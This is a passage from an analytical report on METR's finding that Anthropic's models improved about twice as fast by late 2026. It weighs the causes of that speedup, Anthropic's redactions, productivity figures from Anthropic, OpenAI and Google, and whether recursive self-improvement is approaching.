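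That explanation is still defensible for the released models alone, but less so once the unreleased models are included, because their scores kept climbing steeply after Mythos. However, dprkay redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one, matched the data quite well. This informal exercise, based on few data points, suggests that part of the 1.9 may come from a one-off gain and the rest from a real but smaller acceleration.

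Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration to catching up with the leading companies. A company that is behind can improve quickly for a while by learning from what others have already made work, even if the field as a whole moves no faster. METR also acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later increase.

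### Computing power and the share due to AI

METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the steeper slope, though it is an obvious alternative explanation because more compute usually produces a better model. Anthropic was already adding compute before October 2025, and the old slope includes the effect of that growth. Scores tend to rise by a roughly constant number of points each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. For example, if compute were the only source of progress and Anthropic had been tripling it every year, doubling the slope would have required multiplying compute by nine every year. METR saw Anthropic's figures and found no speed-up in compute growth that could explain the result.

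If training compute kept contributing at its old pace, everything else must have sped up by more than the total did. If half of the earlier progress came from compute and half from better software, as Forethought assumed, software's contribution would have to rise from 0.5 to 1.4 for the total to reach 1.9 times its old rate. Software would then be improving 2.8 times as fast as before.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current increase in the rate of progress. That increase is 0.9 times the old rate, so AI's share is about 0.7 times the old rate. On these figures, Anthropic without AI would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as it used to, and AI raises that to 1.9 times, an increase of about 60 per cent.

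The 80 per cent figure applies to October 2026. METR thinks that other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew afterwards. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them rather than contributing on its own, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. This fits a gradual change, but it also means that the acceleration began before AI became what METR now considers its most important cause.

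Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also hire more researchers, buy more data or run more experiments. Spending and AI overlap as explanations, because a company that pays for thousands of AI agents to write code is spending more and using AI more. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

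### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

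Readers can examine the AECI chart and redraw its lines, as dprkay did, but they can't properly check METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic took out, or much of the evidence behind the 80 per cent figure. METR has tested models for years and its staff saw the data, so its judgement deserves some weight. But METR acknowledges that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Readers might therefore disagree about the causes even if they had the full report.

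Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published much more detailed data. McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but it would be a weaker reason to withhold aggregate figures, such as how fast the number of experiments grew.

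An earlier Anthropic report shows what outside access can add. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research considerably faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

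The public statement may have been literally correct, since 1.97 is below 2, but most readers would have imagined a much lower figure. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

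Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company planned to sell shares to the public later in November, and fast progress attracts investors. This is a reason to be wary of the figures Anthropic chose to publish, but it doesn't explain METR's estimate well, since METR is funded by donations and Anthropic's own public report had given a lower figure. However, METR depends on AI companies for access, and Anthropic decided which parts of the evidence the public could see. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their estimate merely reflected their expectations.

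### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published several other measures of how much its models contribute. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. On the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

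No outsider has audited these figures, and most of them don't measure the pace of research. The share of code Claude writes would be high even if engineers spent all the time they saved on checking its work. The 52-fold speedup on a test depends partly on how slow the original code was. It doesn't make training a new model 52 times as fast, just as AlphaEvolve's faster matrix operation barely shortened Gemini's training.

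The eightfold increase in code is closer to a measure of output, but Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. When code takes less effort to write, people write more of it, including code that has some value but wouldn't have been worth an engineer's time before. In METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone make an individual Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive. His argument concerns individuals, and a company can speed up by less than its researchers do.

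In September 2026 Anthropic added another measure, the share of its AI R&D that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It reported a rise from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by the middle of 2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Anthropic's measure is more relevant than lines of code, because leading a task involves more than writing code. But Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The tasks that AI takes over first are also probably the easiest to hand over, so the share can rise quickly to a quarter and then slow down well before it reaches 100 per cent.

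### Why employees' estimates are weak evidence

The largest estimates come from Anthropic's employees. In informal polls on Slack, users of the most capable internal model estimated in October that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about half that gain. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

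To answer such a question, people have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, and they can't check their guess. They may also confuse speed with value. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value AI helped them create, because AI can change which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to spend ten minutes building an interactive display of her data that would have taken two days by hand. But without AI she might never have built it, and it may be worth only a few minutes of her time.

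Survey design can add to the problem. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report by Anthropic and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answers were coarse, and the framing of the questions could influence the results. METR's previous research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

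It is also unclear what a multiple such as four or twelve means. Anthropic's staff had earlier estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a strict reading, in which the company would be just as happy to lose all its AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The author doubts that Anthropic's gain was anywhere near that large.

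Even if each person's estimate were accurate, the company would speed up by less, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. In the previous section's formula for research effort, with ρ at −0.2, twelve times as much labour makes research only about three times as fast. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate of a doubling, but they do little to support it, because they would also be compatible with a wide range of other results.

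### OpenAI, Google and tasks outside benchmarks

OpenAI has published similar evidence about its own research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 working days of effort for every eight hours of human labour. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000.

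These figures measure how much the researchers use AI, not how much they benefit from it. Among researchers who run experiments, the average number per person reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that more computing power had become available at the same time. Its agents still did very little high-level planning.

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as writing that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement.

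Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks are misleading. AECI consists largely of tasks that a computer can grade, such as programming problems with tests, whereas researchers' requests are often vague and depend on messy code. He calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real internal tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. The figure for Google is about nine minutes, based on data that Google DeepMind released with Gemini 4 Argon. Estimates extrapolated from capability scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

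METR's *Notes* also report that project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' solutions that passed the SWE-bench tests. METR limits its estimate of a doubled rate to "well-specified tasks" and accepts that the index may exaggerate the real improvement.

Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length, which is by the time a generally skilled programmer takes. Someone who knows the code well may finish up to ten times as fast, but that would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Short tasks can also save a great deal of time when an agent does hundreds of them and a person combines the results, which is roughly how Anthropic's researchers describe their work. A constant gap also has no effect on the rate of progress. If agents handled real tasks only a thirtieth as long as the benchmarks suggest, but both lengths doubled every four months, performance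 on real work would be about 20 months behind and improving just as fast.

Naam's stronger point is that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Researchers may have given better agents harder and vaguer requests, which would hide some of the improvement. The data also cover only four months at one company, and METR's estimate concerns a different company. But if Anthropic's models improved twice as fast on its index and no faster on the work its researchers need done, the feedback to research would be much weaker than the index suggests. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data on real tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether this has happened.

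### One step up or a rising rate

If METR is right that Anthropic's scores now rise by 29 points a year instead of 15, the forecast for the following year depends on what caused the change. The table assumes that staff, spending and computing power keep growing as they did before.

| Cause of the increase | Points in the year to October 2026 | Points in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off jump, such as a move to larger models | 29 | about 15 |
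| AI tools that raised the speed of research once | 29 | about 29 |
| Feedback in which each gain speeds up research further | 29 | more than 29 |

We can't tell these cases apart from a single doubling. Progress at a steady 29 points a year would be very fast, but it would be exponential growth with a shorter doubling time, not the super-exponential growth that an intelligence explosion requires. An office that replaces typewriters with computers may likewise double its output one year but not the next.

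A further rise wouldn't be enough either if Anthropic was also spending more. Self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without extra people or computers, and Anthropic's staff and computing resources are not staying the same. Researchers would have to estimate how much the extra inputs contributed and check whether the rate would still have risen without them. METR's estimate doesn't show whether each index point raises research productivity enough to pass the threshold of about 15 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

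Ideas tend to get harder to find, so a company with a fixed staff and fixed computing power should normally slow down. If Anthropic still gained 29 points a year under those conditions, its models would have to be offsetting the slowdown, which would be evidence of strong feedback even without acceleration.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, so it considers the risk of faster acceleration significant. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Mowshowitz goes further and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That forecast depends on the feedback in the last row of the table, and a single year at a higher rate is weak evidence for that feedback.

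Comparable figures from a second company would help to distinguish a general acceleration from Anthropic catching up. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assesses self-improvement as a capability in its own right, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a version of the Epoch index that OpenAI made for its own models. But a further rise may be hard to detect on any index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update on public models, concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.
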